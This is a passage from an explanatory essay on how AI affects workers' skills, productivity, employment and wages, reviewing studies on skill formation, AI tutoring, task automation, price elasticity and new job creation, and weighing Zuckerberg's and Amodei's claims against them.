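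A similar problem limits *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment with people of different levels of education. Only 25% of the less educated participants who worked without AI said the task was not at all like their job or anything else they had faced, so for most of them the experiment tested how well they did work that was at least partly familiar.

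The customer-support study comes closer to measuring whether AI widens the range of tasks people can do. The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, where agents had little experience but the AI still had enough examples. It also improved the agents' English, especially that of international staff. Some agents could presumably now handle conversations they couldn't have handled before, though only within customer support.

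Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals to see how experts and novices work with AI. Experts more often broke the work into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its answers critically, while novices more often handed the task over, pasted in the result and checked it superficially. People who worked in ways that preserved their understanding also tended to get less of the task done. The sample is small, so larger studies need to test this pattern, but it suggests that a novice under pressure to deliver has a reason to give up on understanding the work.

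The rest of the evidence is mostly self-reports and company data. Anthropic's employees reported doing extra work with Claude, though some of it may be work they could always do but never had time for. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found that scientists report more insights from other fields.

OpenAI's data on scientists suggest more ordinary uses. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing, which every scientist could already do, made up over half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request required more expertise.

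Even so, AI has widened people's range. The best models now match professionals at writing many well-specified documents, so someone who could never have written such a document can ask for one. But researchers have largely not tested whether people can use AI to finish unfamiliar work to a standard that someone will pay for, and Zuckerberg's argument depends more on this than on any speedup.

### What people still know afterwards

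In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who programmed in Python every week but didn't know Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that handle several operations at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request, and the other coded by hand. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

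The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. They averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The gap was widest on debugging, which means finding faults in code and their causes. This matters because people who let AI write their code will need to catch its mistakes.

The average hides large differences between ways of using AI. Shen and Tamkin went through screen recordings and sorted AI users into six groups, 24 people in all. Anthropic, which published a summary of the study, gives these results:

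| How they used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then gradually handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
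| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the hand-coders and were quicker than most other AI users, so people can use AI and still end up with the skill. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with. Only two people did clearly better than the hand-coding average. The quiz also came straight after the task, so the study doesn't show whether the gap would last.

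A more capable model would probably not have changed the results much, because the assistant could already write correct code for the whole task. Findings about learning may therefore stay valid longer than findings about speed. Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer cohorts of people developing elite skills practise in a style consistent with AI use, but it can't establish that AI caused the change.

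Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found something similar in school mathematics. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, they compared three groups of high-school students during practice sessions. Nearly 1,000 students in Turkey took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication. One group had only traditional resources such as the textbook. Another had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers.

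KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the textbook group, and students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. On a later test without AI, the GPT Base students scored 17% worse than the textbook group and the GPT Tutor students scored about the same, so the students' practice results were a poor measure of what they had learned.

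As *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out, the tutoring design only reduced the harm. The students got more than twice as many practice answers right but did no better on the test. The same paper describes a more encouraging trial in undergraduate physics, in which students learned more in the short run from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active-learning classes.

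The strongest evidence that AI can improve retained skill comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, November 2026), which covered 7,200 students in 55 classes. Instructors designed their own AI tools, including coaches that ask questions, practice tutors and role-plays with simulated clients. The researchers randomly chose which classes got the tools immediately and which waited a term. On exams without AI, classes with the tools scored 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations higher than the waiting classes. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to between the 60th and 63rd percentile. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish study, are co-authors.

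The estimate of the effect is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.51 at the level of whole classes. The courses were mostly in applied science and mathematics, and the trial was too small to tell which tools worked best. Some of the gain may also have come from instructors rethinking their courses, with or without AI. Still, over full terms, Li and colleagues measured what students could do unaided and found that it improved.

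Most of these instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. Students do this less consistently on their own. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a survey of college students in science and engineering in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers.

Employees can also learn from AI at work. In the customer-support study, when software faults made the assistant unavailable, agents still did better than they had before they got it. The gain was largest among those who had followed its suggestions most closely, so extra months in the job probably don't explain all of it. These agents were responsible for what they sent to real customers, which gave them a reason to read each suggestion. Shen and Tamkin's engineers could let the assistant write everything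 and move on. This difference may explain why the two studies had opposite results, though neither tested it.

When trainees use AI, their work may improve faster than their own skills, which is a risk for employers. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) makes this point about finance, where beginners have traditionally developed judgement through tasks that AI now shortens. A bank that looked only at finished work would think a trainee had become more capable, and might discover the mistake only when the AI got an unusual case wrong.

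### When the next stage can't keep up

Even when AI makes people much faster at one task, they may not finish more work overall. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK. Those who reported net time savings put them at just under seven hours a week on average and mostly spent the time on more research, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). But Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

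Suppose a laboratory comes up with ten ideas a month and can test ten. If AI doubles the number of ideas its scientists can come up with, the backlog grows by ten a month and the laboratory gets no more results. It will get more results only if AI also helps choose which ideas to test, or if the laboratory pays for more people and equipment to run the tests. If it hires, it will want people who can run experiments, and they may not be the people whose work AI has sped up.

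Checking also uses up some of the saved time. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. Checking is much harder in some fields than in others. A mathematician can test a proof against formal rules, but a biologist checking AI's prediction of a protein's function has to make the protein and try it in a living system.

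These figures should be discounted somewhat. The scientists estimated their own savings, and Google, which co-led the study, sells AI. Hall also notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have brought in too many frequent AI users.

*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes the same problem on a very small scale. Three teams doing research under time pressure logged 33 exchanges with AI. They accepted one output, modified five and recorded no decision on the other 27. The teams may have been too busy to record their decisions, but all three also said they had trouble absorbing the material as fast as it arrived.

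### An app its maker can't repair

Suppose the bookkeeper, who has never programmed, asks an AI agent to build a small web app that shows shop owners their cash forecast every morning. The app works, and three shops start paying for it. Then the bank changes the format of its data files, and the app counts some payments twice. The bookkeeper can't find the fault because she can't read the code.

Her assisted performance has clearly grown, because a year earlier she would have had to pay a programmer, but her retained skill in programming has not. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that having AI write the whole app will have taught her little about how it works, and even less about how to fix it. It is still reasonable to call her more capable, since accountants also do useful work with spreadsheet software they can't repair.

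The bookkeeper may not need to repair the app herself. Claude now writes nearly all of Anthropic's code, so there is a fair chance an agent could fix a small app if she described the problem. But somebody has to notice the problem first. She probably would, because she knows roughly what each shop takes in a week, and a forecast that counts payments twice would look wrong to her. A school-leaver with the same AI could have produced the same app but would see nothing odd in the numbers. The bookkeeper's knowledge of bookkeeping, most of which she learned without AI, protects her customers.

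This also affects who could sell the app. The school-leaver can sell it only until something goes wrong, while the bookkeeper can assure buyers that someone competent looks at the forecasts. But shop owners can also ask an AI agent for a similar app, in which case they pay the AI company instead of either seller. The more people who can build an app like this with AI, the less any of them can charge for it. Because all these people gained the ability at once, it is useful to each of them but hard to earn a living from. The bookkeeper's judgement about the figures is scarcer, so she has a better chance of being paid for it.

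The school-leaver could acquire that judgement too. Until recently, one way was to spend a couple of years entering invoices and matching bank records, the two tasks AI has almost entirely taken over.

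## When a more capable worker is more in demand

When workers can do more in an hour, employers may need fewer or more of them. Suppose ten self-employed bookkeepers each keep the books for ten shops in a town. AI then lets each of them serve twenty shops in the same hours. If the shops want no more bookkeeping than before, five bookkeepers can do all of it. But the price of bookkeeping will probably fall, and some shop owners who used to keep their own books may start paying a bookkeeper. The number of bookkeepers the town needs depends on how many of these owners hire one.

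Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. If output per worker rises by a factor of A (here 2) and the price falls in step, to 1/A of its old level, sales grow by a factor of A^e. Since each worker now produces A times as much, the number of workers changes by a factor of A^e / A, or A^(e − 1).

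| Elasticity (e) | Shops served at $150 | Bookkeepers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 141 | about 7 |
| 1 | 200 | 10 |
| 2 | 400 | 20 |

An elasticity of 0.5 means about 29% fewer jobs, and an elasticity of 2 means twice as many. In every row, a bookkeeper who still has work earns the same $3,000 a month as before but now serves twenty shops.

Elasticities differ a lot between products. Todd (2025), in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, points out that he would still file only one tax return a year if AI halved the cost, whereas people took many more taxi rides once Uber made them cheaper. A single company can also face a much higher elasticity than its industry, because it can win customers from competitors. So Anthropic's growth in engineering jobs is poor evidence about the demand for software engineers in general.

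The formula's assumptions often fail. The price falls in step with productivity only if labour is the whole cost and competition forces sellers to pass on all the savings. If half of the $300 pays for rent and software, doubling the bookkeepers' productivity lowers the price only to $225. With an elasticity of 2, sales then rise by 78% and employment falls by 11%. The elasticity would have to be about 2.4 to keep all ten bookkeepers in work.

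For the same reason, AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that workers should worry most about AI that is only slightly better than they are. Such AI can take their jobs without making anything much cheaper.

The formula also assumes that wages, quality and the elasticity stay constant. Todd notes that employment in British textiles grew enormously when machines made the industry more productive, but fell several generations later. One likely reason is that people eventually had most of the cloth they wanted. With AI, the most doubtful assumption may be that new customers will hire a bookkeeper rather than use the AI themselves.

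### One person's gain and everyone's

The first bookkeeper in town to get AI can take on twenty shops while the price is still close to $300, and earn nearly $6,000 a month, mostly by winning customers from the other nine bookkeepers. Once they all have AI, the price falls to $150 and she is back to $3,000, if she is one of those who stay in business. She is as capable as she was when she earned twice as much, but most of the benefit now goes to the shop owners.

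The experiments in the previous section can measure how much more a worker produces with AI while prices stay the same, but not what an occupation earns once everyone in it has the same tool. This is a problem for Zuckerberg's argument because he wants everyone to have the tool, which would push prices down, as with the bookkeeper's app.

Employment and pay can therefore grow at different rates. Todd expects more jobs for restaurant servers as people get richer, but no unusually large rise in their pay, because many people can learn the work with little training.

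### Which part of the job AI takes

The calculation so far treats every hour of bookkeeping as the same kind of work, but a job contains easy tasks and hard ones. David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT argue in *Expertise* (2025) that the effect of automation depends on whether it removes the easy tasks or the hard ones. In their model, a worker can do any task at or below their level of expertise, and everyone in an occupation has to be able to do all the tasks that machines don't do.

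If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average. Workers spend more of their time on what they do best, fewer people qualify, and pay rises while employment falls. If the machine takes over the hardest tasks, people with less training can enter the occupation, so employment rises and pay falls.

Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two occupations that computers changed from the 1980s onwards. Accounting clerks lost routine work, such as recording transactions, and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost some of their more expert work, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking. The table shows hourly pay, adjusted for inflation.

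| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Pay in 1980 | Pay in 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

They then tested the idea on 303 US occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. They rated a task as more expert if its description used rare words that belong to a particular field. Relative to the economy as a whole, occupations that lost expert tasks tended to have falling pay and rising employment, while those that lost easy tasks tended to have rising pay and falling employment. Separately, occupations whose total number of tasks fell tended to shrink.

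The model assumes an elasticity above 1, but Autor and Thompson acknowledge a simpler explanation for the lost jobs, which is that businesses may have had all the bookkeeping they wanted. If output per clerk had doubled, an elasticity of about 0.45 would have produced the same fall in employment. But weak demand alone wouldn't explain why the remaining clerks' pay rose by 39%, so the expertise model still helps explain what happened.

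AI has taken over the easy part of the bookkeeper's job, the invoices and the matching. The model therefore predicts that bookkeepers will become fewer and better paid, and that beginners will find it harder to enter the occupation, much as beginners have at Anthropic. For app-making, where AI does the expert part, the model predicts the opposite, with more people each earning a little. Zuckerberg predicts that employment will hold up or grow, but an occupation can also grow because its work has become easier and worse paid.

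It is too early to say whether AI is generally raising or lowering the expertise that jobs require. In *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, a discussion paper from the labour economics network IZA, Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026) looked for such changes between 2011 and 2025. They used O*NET, which rates about 120 abilities, skills and fields of knowledge by how important each is to an occupation and what level of it the job requires. They multiplied the two ratings to measure required proficiency. They measured AI exposure in two ways, one based on models' scores on 383 benchmarks and the other on the volume of AI research and news related to each ability.

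Within occupations, required proficiency rose more for the abilities that were more exposed to AI. A 0.25 difference in exposure, on a 0-to-1 scale, was associated with an increase of about half a percentage point. But when the economists combined all the abilities in an occupation, the same difference was associated with a decline of 3.5 points on the benchmark measure and 6.5 points on the other. They conclude that exposed jobs are becoming more specialised, requiring a narrower range of abilities.

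There are several reasons to doubt that AI caused these associations. Most of the period came before ChatGPT, and O*NET updates occupations at different times, so some of the "2025" ratings are years old. The measure based on research and news ranks physical stamina as the most exposed ability. When Cantarella and colleagues left importance out of the proficiency ratings, the increase within occupations shrank by more than half on the benchmark measure and almost disappeared on the other. The combined score can also fall because jobs require lower levels of the same abilities, rather than a narrower range of them.

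If the narrowing is real, employers are asking for less breadth while Zuckerberg expects people to gain more of it. Both could happen, since O*NET describes what jobs require, not everything the people in them can do.

### When the whole depends on every part

Autor and Thompson's model is about who can do the remaining tasks. AI can also make those tasks more valuable by giving workers more time for them. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model is named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It multiplies the quality of all the steps together to get the quality of the product, so one bad step can ruin it. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks.

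Suppose a lawyer works 40 hours a week, with ten hours each on research, drafting, strategy and advising clients. Ten hours on a task produce a quality of 1, and quality grows in proportion to time spent. The week's output is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If AI takes over research and drafting at quality θ, the lawyer has 20 hours each for strategy and advice. Both reach a quality of 2, so output is θ × θ × 2 × 2 = 4θ². If the AI is as good as the lawyer was, output quadruples. If the AI is 60% as good, output still rises to 1.44. Output falls below its old level only if θ is less than 0.5.

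Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the general version. If a worker has h hours for n tasks and adds a units of quality per hour, automating k of the tasks changes output from (ah/n)^n to θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k).

Gans and Goldfarb show that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because AI raises the value of the tasks people still do. They also conclude that exposure scores, which just add up the tasks AI could do, overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other.

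The example overstates the lawyer's gain, because twice the time rarely makes advice twice as good. If ten hours were enough to get the strategy right, another ten will add little, and output will fall unless the AI is nearly as good at research and drafting as the lawyer was. Clients must also be willing to pay for the improvement. Imas makes this point about demand too, noting that higher output per worker can raise wages and still lead to layoffs.

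The O-ring model also suggests that job losses may come suddenly. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may adopt several kinds of automation at once, even if AI improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the return to automating the others. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, reaches a similar result for workers who get better at one task by doing another. These workers will keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, so automating the first few tasks changes output very little, but automating the rest changes it much more.

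Employers have a further reason to automate the last task in a job. Imas imagines a task that costs $10 million to automate. Automating it saves the company the whole wage if it is the only task left, but if 19 other tasks still need a person, the company must keep paying someone to do them. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who have higher exposure scores but do seven or eight different things. If exposed occupations are becoming narrower, more jobs will resemble the truck driver's.

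### Amodei's remaining 10%

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, who had spent much of the previous year warning about job losses, described a more hopeful possibility. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", and that 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. He had already made this argument in an October 2024 essay, quoted by societas.online, for "as long as AI is only better at 90% of a given job". *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) nonetheless presents it as a change of narrative.

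He did not hold this hopeful view consistently. In January 2026 he had called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", and in June he said that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. The hopeful view and the warnings can both be true if they describe different stages of automation.

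Amodei's arithmetic is correct, since a worker who needs a tenth of the time for each case can handle ten times as many. But everyone keeps their job only if customers then buy ten times as much. By the formula above, if the price also falls tenfold, an elasticity of 0.5 would eliminate 68% of the jobs, while an elasticity of 1.5 would more than triple them.

The remaining work can also grow because workers do it to a higher standard. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and takes more care over strategy. If 90% of the work were automated, a law firm with four times as many clients could keep all its lawyers busy by spending two and a half times as long on the remaining 10% for each client. The clients would have to want that extra attention enough to pay for it.

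The statement also assumes that everyone in the occupation already does some of the 10%, or can learn to. In a large law firm, junior lawyers may do most of the document review and partners most of the strategy. Automating 90% of the firm's work could then remove nearly all of a junior's job and very little of a partner's. Lichtenberg makes a similar point about first-year associates.

Employers can also redraw jobs. If AI does 90% of a job held by ten people, a company might combine the remaining work into one full-time post instead of keeping all ten and giving them new tasks. In Gans's example, a hospital where AI reads the scans could give radiologists a broader role that includes supervising the AI, or split the work between a senior doctor who talks to other physicians and a specialist who monitors the model. Demirer also treats job boundaries and wages as fixed in the short run but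 open to change in the long run. Early studies of AI at work may therefore look reassuring partly because employers haven't yet reorganised.

Amodei said that companies can choose between doing the same work with fewer resources and doing more with the resources they have, and that doing more takes creativity. He also warned that AI is advancing faster than earlier technologies, which leaves less time for new demand to appear and for workers to adjust.

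The argument weakens as the automated share approaches 100%. If people do a fraction r of the original work, each can handle 1/r times as many cases, which is ten times as many at 90% automation and a hundred times as many at 99%. Few occupations could find a hundred times as many customers, so most workers in the others would have to move to other work. At 100%, people would do none of the work, however many customers there were.

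Across the whole economy, wages could depend heavily on whether AI automates 99% of tasks or all of them. Todd describes a simulation by Epoch AI in which wages rise about tenfold, then plunge in the late 2030s when AI takes over the last tasks that had limited production. In the same simulation, wages keep rising if people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks. But workers have to move into those remaining tasks, and *GATE* (2025), which documents the model, shows that the faster they move, the less those tasks limit output.

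In another model, from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), total wages rise at first but begin to fall before automation is complete. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that with enough computing power the economy automates all the work essential for growth, leaving people at most with work that growth doesn't depend on. These results depend on what each model assumes about the last tasks left to people, and no one can yet observe whether some of those tasks will always need people.

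*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that total income from work can collapse even while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. For example, if 1,000 jobs at $50,000 become ten jobs at $200,000, average pay quadruples but total pay falls by 96%.

Most jobs are still some way from that point. Lichtenberg reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no occupation in O*NET in which Claude handles every task. Complete replacement is therefore unlikely for now, but large cuts are still possible, because an employer can lay off nine out of ten workers even if one task still needs a person.

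### Cash machines and bank tellers

Bank tellers are the best-known historical example of a job that grew after machines took over much of it. According to Todd, cash machines reduced the number of tellers per branch from 21 to 13. This made branches much cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them. With 13 tellers per branch, it would take about 62% more branches to employ as many tellers as before. Total teller employment rose for two decades, and tellers spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers.

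This looks a lot like Amodei's remaining 10%. The machine took over a routine task, the rest of the job grew to fill the time, and cheaper branches created enough demand to keep tellers employed. In the 1990s the US also relaxed its rules on where banks could open branches, which probably contributed to the expansion.

Then online banking spread, and teller employment fell. Todd sees this as a common pattern, in which partial automation adds jobs and more thorough automation removes them. Online banking let customers do their banking without visiting a branch, so the work that cash machines had left to tellers lost its value, even though no machine had to reproduce a teller's conversation at the counter.

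A bookkeeper could lose her remaining work in the same way. Her advice on cash may be better than any AI's, but the shop owner may stop asking for it if his payment system warns him when he is about to run short.

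## Whether AI is creating new work for people

Bank tellers who lost their jobs to online banking had to find other work, and so will bookkeepers whose customers stop needing them. Some will move into existing occupations, and others will do new work, meaning tasks and occupations that did not exist before. Price elasticity can help predict how many people an existing occupation will employ, but not how many jobs will appear in occupations nobody has thought of yet.

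Zuckerberg's optimism depends heavily on those unknown occupations. In Meta's essay, he describes a "natural balance in the economy" between companies that automate to serve people more efficiently and individuals who gain new skills to serve "more advanced needs". He doesn't say what maintains it. Economists have proposed a mechanism, but it is less reassuring than his phrase suggests.

### A race between automation and new tasks

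The best-known version is in *The Race between man and machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018). Its model places all the tasks in the economy on a line from N − 1 to N, ordered by how much better people are at them than machines. Machines do the tasks below a point I and people do the rest, so people's part of the line has length N − I. A company raises I when it automates another task and raises N when it creates a new task for people. The line always has length 1, so each new task at the top replaces an old one at the bottom, much as typing pools disappeared.

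Suppose work is divided into 100 tasks, numbered 1 to 100. Machines do the first 40 and people do the other 60. In one year, companies automate tasks 41 and 42. If they also create tasks 101 and 102, these replace tasks 1 and 2, and people still do 60 tasks. If they create only task 101, it replaces task 1, and people do 59. After twenty years at that rate, people would do 40.

In the simplest version of the model, where every task gets the same share of spending, N − I is also labour's share of national income. That share would fall from 60% to 59% in the first bad year. That drop doesn't mean that 1% of people lose their jobs or that pay falls. If output per worker grew by 3% in the same year, average pay would still rise by about 1.3%.

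Profit tends to restore the balance. Automation raises productivity more than it raises wages, so labour becomes cheap relative to what it can produce. Companies then save less by automating the next task and earn more by finding new things for people to do. Suppose a new service takes an hour of someone's work and customers would pay $30 for it. Nobody will offer it if the wage is $32, but somebody probably will if the wage is $28. Wages don't have to fall for this to happen, since the service also becomes profitable if the wage rises from $32 to $34 while the price customers would pay rises from $30 to $36.

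This is a real reason to expect new work, but labour has to become relatively cheap first, so workers feel the imbalance before anything corrects it. The process also differs from Zuckerberg's balance, in which individuals learn new skills. In the model, companies correct the imbalance when they notice a profitable way to use people. A bookkeeper who has learned to make forecasts still needs one of those companies to hire her, or customers of her own.

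Acemoglu and Restrepo say that new tasks need not appear as fast as automation removes old ones, and that the correcting force may be too weak. It fails completely if machines become so cheap relative to wages that automating every task is profitable. It can also fail partially if inventors find a lasting way to automate more easily but no easier way to create tasks for people. The economy can then settle into a new balance in which people do less of the work.

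For AI, I would worry most about the assumption that people start out better than machines at the newest tasks. In the past this was nearly always true, because someone had to do a new task for a while before anyone could design a machine for it. A general-purpose AI model might be able to do a new task on the day a company thinks of it. The variables N and I would then rise together, and nobody would be hired to do the new task.

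### Forty years of balance and thirty without it

Acemoglu and Restrepo used this framework in a later paper, *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), to study the US economy since the Second World War. They call the loss of tasks to machines "displacement" and the creation of new tasks for people "reinstatement". The internet caused both, since companies needed fewer corporate librarians but started hiring web designers and search engine optimisers. The National Bureau of Economic Research gives a short account of the study in *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019).

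The first three rows of the table show how much displacement and reinstatement changed the demand for labour each year. The last row shows the growth of total pay per head of population.

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Net effect | about 0 | −0.35% |
| Growth in pay per head | 2.5% | 1.33% |

The economy behaved roughly as Zuckerberg describes for forty years, but over the next thirty, displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed down. The resulting net loss of 0.35% a year reduced the demand for labour by about 10% over those thirty years, compared with an economy in which the two had stayed in balance. Manufacturing did far worse, with displacement alone reducing labour demand by about 30%. Both automation and slower productivity growth held pay back after 1987.

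Acemoglu and Restrepo had no direct count of tasks, so they inferred displacement and reinstatement from changes in the share of each industry's income that went to workers, after allowing for changes in wages and the cost of capital. If an industry automated some tasks and created others in the same few years, they could see only the net effect, so their estimates of both rates are probably too low. The estimates also end in 2017, so they don't cover the current kind of AI.

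Even so, a balance that disappeared for three decades is hard to call "natural". The later period doesn't support predictions of mass unemployment either, because most people who wanted work still found it, and the damage was mainly to pay.

### Jobs that nobody had in 1940

A more direct way to measure new work is to look for new job titles. The US Census Bureau keeps a long list of titles that its staff use to classify the jobs people write on their forms. When staff keep seeing a title that doesn't fit, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. They added "airplane designer" in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "sommelier" in 2010 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018.

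*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) used these lists to estimate that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The figure was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers. Optimists about AI often repeat the overall figure, usually without explaining how it was estimated. The public data didn't show how many people held each title, so the economists assumed that workers were spread evenly across the titles in an occupation. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they counted 5% of its workers as doing new work.

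Two years later, the same four economists checked this in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), after the Census Bureau gave them access to what individual workers had written about their jobs. They found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970. The older method would have put the figure at about one in three. New job titles evidently tend to have fewer workers than old ones, at least at first.

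We can't simply apply the same correction to the 60%, because it covers a longer period, in which people had more time to move into jobs with new titles. The 2026 team used strict rules for matching people to new titles, so 18.3% may be a little low. But 60% is probably too high, and I wouldn't base an argument on it.

New work seems to have appeared at a fairly steady pace. In 1950, 7.2% of workers were in jobs introduced since 1930, or about 3.6% of the workforce per decade, and the recent figure is about 3.7% per decade. Autor and colleagues warn against reading much into this comparison, because employment in new titles doesn't grow at a constant rate. A steady pace also doesn't fit well with Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that reinstatement slowed after 1987. This may be because a new title counts the same whether it leads to a well-paid profession or a small, badly paid niche, whereas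 Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure depends on how much income goes to workers.

None of this shows whether AI is creating new work now. The latest list in the 2026 study dates from 2018, so it has no job titles introduced since ChatGPT's release. New occupations are also slow to appear on official lists. The Census Bureau added "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000, decades after people started doing that work.

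### Inventions that give people something new to sell

Not every invention creates work for people. Autor and colleagues tested this in the 2024 paper by comparing the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers do, and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, because it might make that output better or more varied. In Anthropic's data, augmentation instead describes how someone uses Claude in a conversation.

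A 1976 patent for automatic mail processing counts as automation for mail handlers. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation for beauty workers, because it gave nail technicians a new service to sell. The method also counts a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat as automation for laundry and dry-cleaning workers. The coat reduced the need for their work without a machine taking it over. Online banking similarly reduced the need for tellers.

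Occupations with more augmentation patents gained more new titles and more jobs, while those with more automation patents lost jobs and didn't gain more new titles. The contrast is more convincing because the same occupations often received both kinds of patent. To check that inventors weren't just following growing occupations, the economists looked at patents that stemmed from breakthroughs two decades earlier and found the same pattern. Since 1980, automation seems to have reduced employment more strongly than before, while augmentation seems to have raised it no more strongly than before. The economists call this last result tentative because they can't precisely compare the sizes of the two effects with their measure.

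These findings support part of Zuckerberg's case. He writes that "Invention, not automation, will be the greatest contribution of superintelligence", and if he's right, the historical pattern favours new work. But the fingernail treatment created jobs because a person had to apply it. If AI invents a new kind of financial forecast and can also produce it, the shop owner gets a better forecast without creating any new work for the bookkeeper. Patents from 1920 to 2018 provide little evidence about inventions that can do the work they create.

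New job titles also arise for reasons other than invention. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the appearance of new titles in the occupations it hit, while changes in the population's age structure sped it up in others. In the 2026 data, only about a third of the people doing new work were in jobs linked to new technology. The others had titles such as conference planner or drama therapist, which reflect changing tastes, incomes and demographics. This suggests that if AI makes people richer, their spending on services from other people could create new work.

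### Who gets the new jobs, and how long they wait

New work usually goes to younger and better-educated people. Autor and colleagues found that in 2011–2023, workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in new work than otherwise similar high-school graduates, even within the same occupation, industry and county. Workers under 30 were the most likely to be in new work, and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely. New work was also more common in cities.

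New work has also shifted to different occupations. In 1950, more than four in ten people doing new work were in production or clerical jobs, which paid about average. In recent years, more than four in ten have been in professional or managerial jobs, the two highest-paid groups. For people without a college education, new work has shifted towards health and personal services, which often pay less than the factory and office jobs where they used to find it. So a 55-year-old bookkeeper who loses her job may be able to get very little of the new work, even if the economy is creating plenty of it.

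When the economists compared similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county, they found that new work paid about 1.8% more, or 3.8% more if the job was linked to new technology. This premium was about 4.7% for job titles introduced between 2000 and 2018 and had disappeared for titles from the 1970s. The most likely reason is that few people have the necessary skills at first and more learn them later, though the newest jobs may simply be better. If AI teaches new skills as well as Zuckerberg expects, the premium might fade faster because the skills would be scarce for less time.

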